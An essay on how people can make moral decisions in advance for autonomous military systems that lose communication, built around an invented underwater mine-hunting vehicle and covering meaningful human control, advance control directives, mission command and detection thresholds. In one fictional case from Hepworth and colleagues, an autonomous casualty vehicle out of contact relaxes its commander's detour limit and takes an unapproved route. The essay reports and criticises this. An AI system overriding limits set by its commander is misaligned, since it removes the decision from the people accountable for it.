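# Moral decisions made in advance for autonomous military systems that cannot communicate

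## Autonomous military systems that lose contact with people

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a military task, such as searching an area, identifying objects or firing a weapon, without a person directing it. Armed forces use these systems on land, at sea, in the air and under water. Many keep a link to an operator who can watch and interrupt. Others lose the link for minutes or days because water or rock blocks the signal, an enemy interferes with it, or the mission requires silence. While the link is down, no commander can decide what the machine should do about, for example, a fishing boat that has drifted into the area. The engineers who built the machine, the staff who planned the mission and the officer who approved it have to make such decisions in advance.

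A machine can be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. A drone can steer itself, for example, while a pilot decides every shot. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter from the Dutch research institute TNO, contrasts autonomous systems with the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those drones did nothing without an instruction from a remote operator, so a human made every decision to release a weapon.

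From 2024 to 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's draft, covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Under this draft, a weapon is no less autonomous because a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair recounts in a transcript (United Nations, 2026).

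### Why contact fails

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so at ordinary communication frequencies a signal gets only a few centimetres into the water, according to Haigh, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity*. Extremely low frequencies do penetrate, but they need very large antennas, carry only tens of bits per second, and are used almost entirely for one-way communication to submarines. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), a paper on sea-to-space networks, gives radio a range of tens of metres. The two figures probably differ because of frequency, but neither range would reach a vehicle several kilometres from its ship. Light has carried up to 10 gigabits per second in experiments, but over less than 100 metres.

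That leaves sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so every kilometre adds 0.67 seconds each way. Haigh and colleagues put the range of acoustic links at tens of kilometres, with data rates of a few kilobits per second over long distances and tens of kilobits per second over moderate ones. An older survey, *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), gives data rates by distance. The table below lists those rates with the delay and the time needed to send a one-megabyte sonar image (an illustrative size).

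| Distance | Data rate | One-way delay | Time to send one megabyte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 km | At most 100 kb/s | Up to 0.7 s | At least 80 s |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20 kb/s | 0.7 to 3.3 s | About 7 minutes |
| 5 to 100 km | About 10 kb/s | 3.3 to 67 s | About 13 minutes |
| Over 100 km | At most 1 kb/s | Over 67 s | Over 2 hours |

These times are optimistic because they assume the link never drops. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) gives a much wider range of speeds for acoustic links, from 100 kilobits per second down to 10 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, the same image would take nine days to send. Shallow water makes communication harder because sound bounces off the surface and the seabed. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports that the echoes can be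 spread over more than 100 milliseconds, long enough at 10 kilobits per second for a thousand more bits to arrive and overlap with them. Sending also drains the battery, and *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* estimates that a link of several kilometres takes tens of watts.

A vehicle 20 kilometres away could still send a short message, such as "object found", and have an answer in roughly half a minute. But at that distance its operator cannot look at what the sonar is picking up and judge each object in time. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues also conclude, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, that without a reliable link, nobody can expect an operator to supervise every decision.

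Above the surface, contact is usually lost because of buildings, tunnels or jamming, in which an enemy deliberately interferes with the radio signal. *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a research project at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, lists long distance from the commander and long periods on station among the limits on an operator's control of undersea machines. A transmission can also reveal its source, since an enemy who picks it up from two places can work out roughly where the sender is. A commander near a hostile coast may therefore order silence. Planners know about that loss of contact beforehand, but they get no such notice of jamming.

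### From carrying out a decision to making one

Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values. In war, the most obvious of these is bodily integrity, but safety, privacy and freedom also count. The definition includes decisions to hold back or to hand the matter to someone else, as well as decisions whose effects appear only later. For example, software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile doesn't harm anyone by itself, but a person may later open fire based on the label.

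The same chapter holds that people must make all moral decisions, while machines may carry out decisions that people have made. Three weapons show how hard it is to separate making a decision from carrying it out.

A crew fires a guided torpedo at a ship, and the torpedo hits its target. The crew had made the moral decision by the time the torpedo left their vessel, and few people would say that the torpedo made one on impact.

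An intelligent naval mine explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, the characteristic noise the ship makes. People choose this signature and load it into the mine beforehand. They may not know when a ship will make that noise or what else will be nearby at the time.

Another example is an unmanned surface vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. No sensor measures threat directly. The classification is a judgement about what the other vessel is and what it is likely to do, and how the software makes that judgement determines who is attacked.

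van Diggelen and colleagues treat these cases as points on a spectrum with no clear boundary, and leave it to experts to judge whether a given machine has real freedom in interpreting its commands. The chair of the UN group offered something a little firmer in September 2026. In an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he separates a group of targets that the people planning or conducting the attack have determined for themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system determines what to engage. A torpedo fired at a chosen ship seems to fall on one side of that line and the threat-hunting vessel on the other. The mine's place would depend on whether its signature picks out one known ship or a whole type.

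The chair's test is based on who picked the target and leaves out the age of the information they used. A torpedo runs for minutes, but a mine can stay armed for months, and a decision that was sound when somebody armed the mine can be a bad one by the time a ship passes. For machines out of contact, this delay matters at least as much as how precisely anyone described the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

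Discussions of autonomy usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the repeating cycle in which a machine senses, selects an action and acts. A human in the loop can intervene in every cycle, for example by approving each attack before it happens. A human on the loop watches and can step in, but the machine does not wait for approval. A human out of the loop takes no part once the machine has started. Albrecht and colleagues add the term "human in command" for cases where people decide only when and how to use the system.

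These terms describe a stage of a mission better than a type of machine. An underwater vehicle can have a human in the loop while it sits on deck, a human on the loop for its first few hundred metres, and nobody in the loop for the next ten hours.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee much either. Albrecht and colleagues point to rubber stamping, where an operator approves what the machine proposes without the time or expertise to assess it, and to automation bias, people's documented tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, even against their own better judgement. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers through a virtual-reality search mission with robots. Several said that human control mattered but should not require approving many of the robot's activities. Participants also said they felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out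 of sight. One simulated land mission with so few people is thin evidence, but both problems would presumably be worse under water.

Researchers disagree about whether a human in command is enough for "meaningful human control", a standard that many governments and campaigners invoke but that has no generally accepted definition. Roughly, it requires people to be involved enough in a machine's actions to direct them and answer for them. Albrecht and colleagues think a human in command falls short, because the machine's individual decisions after launch are entirely outside human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues do count control that people exercise before the moral problem arises. Both groups accept that the link will fail, but they disagree about whether a decision made in advance can replace one made at the time.

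### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war places three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and moral arguments about autonomous systems often rely on them. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects, not civilians. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution means taking feasible care, before and during an attack, to check what the target is, choose methods that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

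None of these duties can be applied like a formula. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who served in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw and give up the place. According to the chapter, distinction and proportionality offer little guidance here. That may be slightly too strong, since a soldier who expects a building full of families has good reason to rule out the air strike. But the duties don't settle how much extra danger the soldiers should accept to protect people who may not be there.

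The soldiers at that building can at least wait, listen, or look through a window, while a machine out of contact has only its sensors and instructions. Losing contact probably weakens precaution most, because calling off an attack when the facts change requires someone or something to notice the change and recognise that it matters.

### A mine-hunting vehicle and the people around it

Mine clearance combines all of these elements, and a real case arose in 2026. After the US-Israeli war with Iran began in February, Iran said that it had mined waters around the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas had passed before the war. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of the four-month American search. Robotic boats and underwater vehicles used high-resolution sonar to look for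 suspicious objects on the seabed. Divers could then attach a charge to a suspected mine, or robotic craft could destroy it. Nobody was sure how many mines there were. The International Maritime Organization spoke in June of about 80, but the account cites only one confirmed sighting. Britain was preparing for similar work. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy sent a new underwater mine-disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay.

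A diver can look at an object up close before anything explodes. In the invented case used from here on, an underwater vehicle searches for mines without a diver. A navy wants to reopen a channel to merchant ships, so it launches the vehicle from a ship 20 kilometres away. The vehicle searches the seabed with sonar for ten hours, carrying small charges to neutralise (destroy or disable) whatever it classifies as a mine. Cargo ships and fishing boats cross overhead. An acoustic link occasionally carries a few words, but it can't carry images.

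The mine-clearing vehicle can miss a hazard by treating a real mine as harmless, and a ship may strike that mine a week later. It can raise a false alarm and blow up a lost container or a pipeline. It can also classify a mine correctly but set it off while a ferry is passing above. Sometimes it is better to defer, leaving the object alone until a person can judge it, though the channel then stays closed for longer and any mine stays in place.

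This machine is closer to a threat-hunting vessel than to a torpedo, because its software classifies a shape on a sonar image as a mine. Its intended target is an object, which makes distinction easier than it would be for a weapon that targets people, but people nearby are still at risk.

Many people shape what the vehicle does. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages of decision in the use of such weapons, from the political choice to go to war to the attack. A much shorter list is enough for the mine hunt. The vehicle is designed first, often years before the mission. The mission then has three phases, which are planning before launch, execution while the vehicle is away, and review after it returns.

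| Person | When | What this person does in the mine hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement-setter, on the procurement staff | Design | Fixes how many missed mines and false alarms the navy will accept from the product |
| Developer and tester | Design | Choose the sonar images that train the software, and the waters in which to try it out |
| Planner | Planning | Draws the search area, sets the hours, and fixes how close a ship may be when a charge goes off |
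| Commander | Planning | Decides whether to send the vehicle at all, and whether it carries charges or only looks |
| Crew | Execution | Launch and recover the vehicle, and answer the few messages that arrive |
| Investigator | Review | Establishes what happened and why, and what should change |

The designers are the requirement-setter, the developer and the tester, and the operators are the planner, the commander and the crew. The crews of passing ships are not in the table, although they carry much of the risk. Nobody was watching when the vehicle set off a charge or passed an object by, so the investigator has to work from whatever the vehicle recorded and what the others wrote down before it left.

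## Making moral decisions before the mission

Before the mine-hunting vehicle leaves its ship, the planner and the commander know that it may find a mine with a boat nearby, and they can decide what it should do in that case. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, in which people control the machine through its design, settings and orders before the moral problem arises. Under real-time control, people direct the machine while the problem is occurring, for instance by switching to remote steering. An operator 20 kilometres from the vehicle has almost no real-time control, so nobody will make the moral decisions unless someone makes them beforehand.

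### Finding the conflicts and settling them

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose starting with scenarios. Analysts and people who know the job write out how a mission goes when everything works, and then what could go wrong. For each scenario, they ask who makes the moral decisions, when, with what information and under how much time pressure. Then they list the values at stake and identify where those values conflict. The chapter's example is a robot that inspects a house for terrorist activity, which may protect the neighbourhood but invades the residents' privacy. Military staff, ethicists and representatives of civilians should go through the scenarios together, with enough storytelling or virtual reality to make them appreciate the conflict.

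Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle has found what it classifies as a mine, and a fishing boat is drifting 400 metres away. Setting off a charge now could hurt the boat's crew. Waiting drains the battery and keeps the channel closed, and if the vehicle leaves, the mine stays where another ship may hit it. A planner can instruct the vehicle in advance, for example, to wait until no vessel is within one kilometre, and to record the position and move on if that takes more than an hour. Someone from the fishing port might point out that local boats switch off their engines while the nets are down, so a vehicle that listens for engines won't detect them. A naval staff could easily miss that, which is a practical reason for including civilians in the planning.

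The vehicle still has to measure the distance, track the time and set off the charge, but van Diggelen and colleagues argue that it is then carrying out a decision people made. They also count the choice of training examples as prior control. The developer who picks the sonar images is therefore helping to make moral decisions, perhaps without thinking of the job that way.

People can follow all these steps and still do them badly. The chapter proposes checking whether the people in control had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. If they decided beforehand, this means checking whether they could predict the moral circumstances accurately enough. The researchers also suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

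### Time to think against knowledge of the situation

Deciding before the mission gives people more time. A planner can consult a lawyer, try the case in a simulation and change her mind the next day, whereas an operator watching live video may have only seconds to decide. But van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the further a decision is from the problem, the less accurate the information behind it.

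In the mine hunt, the person who sets the requirements works years before launch and may not know which sea the vehicle will search. A week before launch, the planner knows the channel and the shipping timetable. An hour before launch, the commander also knows the weather and which ships have left port, but has little time to rethink the plan. None of them knows where a particular boat will be in the ninth hour of the hunt.

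The chapter's advice is to make moral decisions as early as possible and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments. Operators can make few such adjustments to a machine that is out of contact, so they have little chance to correct for what the planners didn't know.

Conditional instructions solve part of this problem. If the planner has written down what the vehicle should do when a ferry passes, she doesn't have to predict whether one will pass in the ninth hour. But she does have to think of ferries, and the vehicle has to be able to detect them. She may not have thought of life rafts, and the vehicle could fail to detect one because a raft has no engine to hear.

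### Patterns for sharing decisions with a machine

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe ways of dividing work between people and machines as team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to problems that recur when people and machines cooperate. Their running example is a surveillance drone ordered to inspect an area from low altitude. Flying low makes the search thorough but invades the privacy of any civilians who turn out to be there.

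If the communication link works, an operator can watch for civilians and decide how high the drone should fly when they appear. The other patterns in the table use prior control. The chapter applies the drone example to the takeover and to the case where one person decides beforehand, and the table extends it to the remaining patterns.

| Pattern | Before the flight | During the flight | If the link fails |
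| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human takeover | The plan tells the drone to fly low | An operator watches and sets the height when civilians appear | Nobody steps in, and the drone may go on flying low |
| One person decides beforehand | A person forbids low flight over civilians | The drone follows the ban | The ban still applies |
| Several people decide beforehand | A commander sets the ban and a planner marks the villages | The drone follows the ban and the map | Both still apply |
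| Early decision and late check | A person sets the ban | A person can confirm or change the decision until the last moment | Only the early decision is left |

The mine hunt is an example of several people deciding beforehand. This divides the work among people who know different things, but each of them can assume that someone else has dealt with the fishing boats.

A late check would let a person take the actual circumstances into account. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that it may also help prevent what they call sniper's syndrome, the emotional suffering of drone pilots who kill from a great distance, though they don't test this. The mine-hunting vehicle could send a short question, such as whether to detonate with a vessel 900 metres away, but the operator would answer without an image. That's close to rubber stamping, and a planner who considered the same case a week earlier might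 make a better decision.

The patterns with prior control depend on a clean split between a morally sensitive part, which people handle, and a remainder that is safe to leave to the machine. The drone example shows how hard that split is to make. To follow a person's ban on flying low over civilians, the drone has to recognise civilians. If its software mistakes farm workers for soldiers, the drone will fly low over them despite the ban.

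Van Diggelen and colleagues also discuss machines with a computational model of human values. A drone with such a model would work out how high to fly without a briefing. In 2023 they noted that the technology was generally thought to be in its infancy. They add that if all the values in the model come from people, the machine's decisions are arguably under indirect human control. They also say this may be the only feasible kind of prior control for very capable machines in complex settings. A more modest machine would only recognise that a situation is morally sensitive and leave the decision to a person. If it were out of contact, it could stop and defer, provided that deferring is safe.

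### What soldiers and nurses reported

The virtual-reality study with eight soldiers was an early attempt to learn what users want from such a team. Participants walked on a treadmill through a simulated town in a fictional country, where an explosion had hit a block of flats. Teams of three soldiers and five robots searched for victims or secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. The robots were dog-shaped and unarmed, and had the abilities that van Diggelen and colleagues expected such machines to have about eight years later. The researchers wanted to examine situations with a robot in sight, a robot out of sight, a house search, the sorting of victims by urgency, and a robot without a network connection.

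The soldiers were reluctant to approve many of the robot's activities, so the researchers added a requirement that the team communicate less and named prior control as one way to meet it. Participants also found it hard to tell whether a robot they could see was friendly or hostile.

A week later the soldiers came back for a workshop on values, where they discussed conflicts between their own safety and that of civilians, and between speed and care. One said that troops unwilling to take risks might as well have stayed at home, and another would always put care ahead of speed. They wanted robots to assist while people remained responsible. They also asked for training with the robots and thought that briefings and debriefings would be very important. Their most useful request for this topic was for detailed what-if scenarios, each with instructions that the robot could carry out at the right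 moment, because they knew from experience that missions seldom follow the plan.

This is a helpful list of what likely users want, and the request for what-if instructions supports the conditional approach. But the study didn't test prior control. The researchers hadn't yet chosen a team pattern, didn't compare decisions made in advance with live ones, and didn't report separate results for the situation without a connection. Everyone in the workshop was a soldier. The town's residents, whose privacy and safety were at stake, might have ranked the values differently.

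*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) tested three patterns of teamwork that differed in how much a software agent did by itself, though in medicine. Ambulance nurses worked with the agent in a simulated pandemic, assigning patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home. There were too few beds to follow every medical guideline, so the team had to make moral choices under time pressure. In interviews and by thinking aloud, the nurses reported that they felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later.

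This is a difficulty for prior control, because the planner of a mine hunt may not learn for a week that a ship has struck a mine the vehicle passed by. But the nurses worked under time pressure, which planners mostly don't face, and a person who feels less responsible is still just as responsible. At most, this exploratory study gives armed forces a reason to show planners the results of their decisions.

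Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a machine can act alone and still be under meaningful human control. This requires its behaviour to fit human values and the applicable ethical guidelines, and people to feel in control, for example because they gave the instructions beforehand and checked that the machine followed them. If the machine cannot communicate during the mission, they can check this only after it returns.

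### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes recording these decisions in a formal document called an advance control directive. It would authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The idea comes from advance care directives, which patients began using in the 1970s to refuse treatment, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, near the end of life. The patient decides while still able to, and others act on the decision later.

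A commander prepares and signs the directive, which requires intimate knowledge of the system. Devitt suggests that, as a rule, the higher commander should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. Senior leaders would get a summary of the key decision points. The commander would work with a team that includes lawyers, technical and operational experts, and specialists in simulation and decision-making.

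Their main tool is simulation at a speed that suits people. A vehicle that crosses an ocean at a few knots does almost nothing for hours, and anyone watching it live would stop paying attention. Devitt would speed the simulation up so the commander sees one decision after another and can judge how the system handles each. Simulations of fast systems, such as automatic defences against cyberattacks, would need slowing down. After many runs, the team sets the conditions under which the system may act.

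Devitt's indicative contents for a directive include:

- a description of the system and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions that it needs
- the types of mission that the directive authorises
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- a division of responsibility between the manufacturer's functions and the behaviour that the commander authorised
- safety procedures, and plans for recovering a damaged machine
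- the records that the system must keep for the after-action review

A directive also has to cover what the system will not do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position. If the commander never considers that case, the vessel will sail on, so the commander has in effect decided not to help.

Devitt argues that people who think an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case should have to set out their justification in a form that others can examine. She doesn't claim that a directive makes a mission acceptable. The chapter names no armed force that uses such directives. Her case study compares them with Australia's existing controls on weapons, and she notes that Australia has not committed to them.

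The medical comparison works best for how people reach the decision. Courts and doctors give more weight to a patient's directive when the patient was well informed and talked with experts repeatedly. If a doctor withheld important facts, the directive carries less weight. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders, arguing that one who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda didn't decide freely enough to be morally responsible. In the mine hunt, that might be a commander who saw the vehicle's test results from clear, sandy seabeds but never heard about the results from muddy ones.

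The record of advance care directives in medicine is a reason to be cautious about copying them. Devitt reports some benefit, for instance for dementia patients, but also extensive evidence that the directives aren't linked to outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly near the end of life, and few conversations go deep enough to cover the possibilities. Devitt argues that a machine is easier to plan for than a human patient because its makers can restrict it to a few functions, and it won't revise its instructions or depart from the authorised actions. This addresses disobedience, but the medical problem was mainly that the situation changed, and a machine that reliably follows its directive will still follow one that is out of date.

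Another difference is that nobody is with an underwater vehicle to interpret its instructions. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive, looks at the patient and works out what the patient would have wanted.

The most serious difference is who bears the risk. A patient accepts risk to their own body, while a commander accepts it largely on behalf of other people. Devitt considers the objection that commanders may take the process less seriously because they aren't in danger themselves. She replies that they do risk something, because they may have to answer for the result and may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't amount to the fishermen's consent. A commander's signature can show who decided and on what grounds, but it lacks the moral force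 that a patient's signature has when the patient's own life is at stake. Whether the risk to the fishermen was acceptable has to be argued on other grounds, such as how many people an open channel protects and how much care the planners took.

### Command through intent

Devitt expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and branches written out. But she also mentions the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982, where she says a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, write that the initial plan underestimated the Argentine defenders and that communication problems then made progress hard to assess. More branches would have helped only if the planners had foreseen these problems.

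Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates the purpose of the mission, the desired result and the limits, and leaves the method to them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating autonomous machines in a similar way in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter that shares its main title with Devitt's. They credit Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" but depart from her approach of well-bounded actions across a range of scenarios. Their machine receives delegated authority and works out its own actions within the commander's intent.

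A fictional mission illustrates how a commander can make these decisions in advance. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky, so the commander uses an autonomous ground vehicle to take the casualty to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one well hidden but slow. The commander chooses the partly covered route and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. It must also notify the commander and recommend what to do if a detour adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. After receiving these instructions, the vehicle reads back the mission, the route and the main constraints.

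Armies use such read-backs to catch misunderstandings early. Madison and colleagues distinguish a confirmation brief, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, from a back brief, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out and manage the risks. Hepworth and colleagues call their vehicle's read-back a back brief, but it sounds closer to a confirmation brief. A machine can repeat an order perfectly and still apply it in a way the commander never expected. The commander would learn more if the vehicle showed what it would do in a dozen awkward cases.

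Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 or 3% to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%, which exceeds the limit. The vehicle sends a message, but it has entered a dead zone and the message fails. It relaxes the constraint and takes the detour to save the casualty. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

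Hepworth and colleagues present this as the sort of initiative a commander would expect from a human team, but they also describe the detour as originally unapproved and beyond the vehicle's risk threshold. One could argue that the vehicle broke no order, since the commander had asked for a notification and hadn't told it to wait for a reply. Still, the vehicle weighed a wounded man's chances against a limit set by its commander and acted on the result. By van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, that looks like a moral decision, and the vehicle made it. Later approval doesn't change that, although the commander could perhaps still have recalled the vehicle.

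A single extra line in the orders, "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%," would have kept the decision with the commander. Devitt's method should produce instructions like this. The two approaches differ most when something happens that the orders don't cover. Devitt's system then has no authority to act, while the vehicle in the story falls back on the commander's intent. Which is better probably depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. A casualty may die if the vehicle stops at a fallen tree. But an underwater vehicle that leaves a suspected mine alone usually leaves the danger unchanged, and someone can return to it, so the narrower authority seems safer for a machine with explosives among civilian boats.

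Hepworth and colleagues also stress that mission command requires communication, repeating the word three times. Their vehicle loses contact for part of one detour. Mission command is much less useful for a machine that is out of contact for ten hours, because the conditions for reporting have no effect when no report gets through.

### Whether prior control is control

Albrecht and colleagues would probably not accept any of these arrangements as meaningful human control once the machine is out of contact. They value such control mainly because it keeps someone close enough to the machine's individual decisions to be genuinely responsible for the harm. They require that person to be significantly involved in the decision and to have the expertise to evaluate it. In their view, a human in command, who chooses only when and how to use the system, does not meet this standard.

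Whether advance decisions count as control depends largely on what "how" includes. A commander who orders the vehicle to clear the channel has decided how to use it, and so has one who signs a long directive with an instruction for drifting fishing boats. In the second case, people have already considered the conflict that later arises, and the machine only detects it. To exclude this from control, Albrecht and colleagues would have to show that somebody must always decide about each instance, but they assert this more than they argue for it.

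Their demand for informed evaluation even favours prior control in some situations, because a planner who has a week and a lawyer to consult comes closer to informed judgement than an operator who has to answer quickly and without an image. They don't regard an operator who approves decisions under time pressure as meaningfully responsible. Similarly, one of Madison and colleagues' two premises for the idea is that pressing a button without understanding the situation isn't acceptable control.

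But Albrecht and colleagues are right about the judgements software makes during the mission, such as whether a particular shape in the mud is a mine. A planner can evaluate a rule about what to do with mines beforehand, but more time to deliberate doesn't help her evaluate a judgement the software hasn't made yet.

Van Diggelen and colleagues rely instead on their distinction between making a moral decision and carrying it out, which lets people exercise meaningful control in advance. This is convincing for the torpedo, but they add a condition that rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. Taken literally, the condition would exclude their own surveillance drone, because the ban on low flight takes effect only when the drone recognises civilians. It would exclude the mine-hunting vehicle for the same reason.

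They could keep the condition and accept that prior control covers very few machines with sensors. It would be more sensible to relax it to allow recognition errors that people knew about and accepted before launch. Prior control would then require people not only to choose a good rule but also to set numerical thresholds for how many errors of each kind to tolerate.

Their argument also assumes that planners can predict the moral circumstances accurately enough, but nobody has defined how accurate the predictions must be. The assumption is reasonable for a channel closed to all traffic but much weaker for a busy fishing ground.

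Part of the disagreement is about what "meaningful human control" means, so researchers could agree on what a commander did and still disagree on whether to call it that. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group that defines the term as informed choices made in sufficient time to influence a system. They read this definition as including control that takes effect hours or months later, such as control through mission preparation and design. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, so they use the term "command" instead.

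*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) treats meaningful human control as something that varies with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available. The mine hunt suggests that control also varies between decisions within a mission, so it helps to judge each decision separately. People fully considered whether to wait for a fishing boat, so their control over that decision is strong if the vehicle can detect the boat. Their control over what counts as a mine is indirect, through training images and accepted error rates. If a life raft drifts over the charge and nobody had thought of life rafts, people had no useful control over how the vehicle responds.

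The dispute still affects which systems armed forces can justify using. Albrecht and colleagues reason that if armed forces must avoid responsibility gaps, and meaningful human control is the only way to avoid them, then fully autonomous weapons are unjustified. They argue that armed forces should then use software that supports human decisions or works in a team with people. For less sensitive uses, they accept that thorough testing and strict rules may be enough. The mine-hunting vehicle falls between these cases because its target is an object, but it carries explosives near people.

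Their advice would be easy to apply here. The commander could send the vehicle without charges, have it record what it finds, and let a person look at the images before a second trip destroys anything. This takes longer and leaves any real mines in the water in the meantime. If the navy can keep ships out of the channel for another day, having a person judge each object is worth the delay. The case for relying on prior control alone is strongest when ships can't wait or when a second trip would put a crew in serious danger.

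## Weighing missed hazards against harm to civilians

When the mine-hunting vehicle detects an object on its sonar, its software estimates the probability that the object is a mine. If the estimate reaches a set level, called the decision threshold, the vehicle sets off a charge. Someone has to choose this threshold before launch. A lower threshold leaves fewer mines for ships to hit, but the vehicle then blows up more lost containers and pipelines, sometimes with a fishing boat nearby.

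### Why moving the threshold can't reduce both errors

Suppose the software gives a half-buried mine a 40% probability of being a mine and an old concrete pipe 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the vehicle misses the mine and blows up the pipe. At 30%, it catches the mine but still blows up the pipe, and at 70%, it spares the pipe but still misses the mine. Lowering the threshold can only add to the contacts that the vehicle treats as mines, so it may reduce misses but never false alarms. Raising the threshold does the opposite.

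Testers can try every threshold on objects whose identity they already know. For each threshold, they plot the share of mines found against the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged. The points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the combinations of error rates the vehicle can achieve. Changing the threshold selects a different point on this curve. To reduce both errors at once, designers need better software, another sensor or a closer look at the object.

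DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported for fiscal 2014 that the US Navy's AN/AQS-20A sonar exceeded the Navy's limits on false classifications in all its operating modes and had trouble meeting the requirement for detecting and classifying mines in shallow water. A stricter standard for calling something a mine would have reduced the false classifications, but the sonar would have missed more mines.

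Better software can reduce false alarms without missing more targets. Daniell (2015), in *Sonar Image Interpretation for Sub-Sea Operations*, compared a new detection algorithm with an older one on cylindrical targets. With both set to find 85% of the targets, the new algorithm's false-alarm rate was 80% lower. Daniell also trained a filter on the texture of the surrounding seabed, and it cut the older algorithm's false-alarm rate by 70% at the same detection rate.

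The second result suggests that a detector has a different curve for each kind of seabed. *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) describes a way to divide the seabed into regions and estimate mine-hunting performance in each while the vehicle is under way. The paper's link from sonar data to performance was only notional, but a planner with a reliable map of performance could set different thresholds for sand and rock.

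### When to act on a contact

The curve shows the available choices, but picking one requires judging how bad each error is. Let M be the harm from missing a mine and F the harm from a false alarm, each measured relative to the right call. Let p be the probability that the contact is a mine.

If the vehicle sets off a charge, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it leaves the object alone, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pM. Acting is better when

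(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed mine is five times as bad as a wasted charge (M = 100 and F = 20), the threshold falls to 20/120, or about 17%, so the vehicle sets off charges against some objects that are probably harmless. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, so doubling both doesn't change it.

This version leaves out harm to people near the explosion when the object is a mine. Let H be the expected harm to bystanders from any detonation. The expected harm from acting now is then (1 − p)F + H, and the threshold becomes (F + H)/(F + M). An H of 10 raises the threshold from 17% to 25%. If a boat comes so close that H reaches 100, the threshold is 100% and the vehicle shouldn't set off the charge. The planner's instruction to wait until no vessel is within one kilometre is a cruder form of the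 same idea, but it is easier to check afterwards.

### A thousand sonar contacts

In this invented example, the vehicle finds 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are mines. The commander chooses between two settings. Setting A finds 95% of the mines and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless objects. Setting B finds 80% of the mines and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless objects. The table gives average results, first for this sea and then for one with 2 mines per 1,000 contacts.

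| Mines per 1,000 contacts | Setting | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | A | 19 | 1 | 98 |
| 20 | B | 16 | 4 | About 20 |
| 2 | A | 1.9 | 0.1 | About 100 |
| 2 | B | 1.6 | 0.4 | About 20 |

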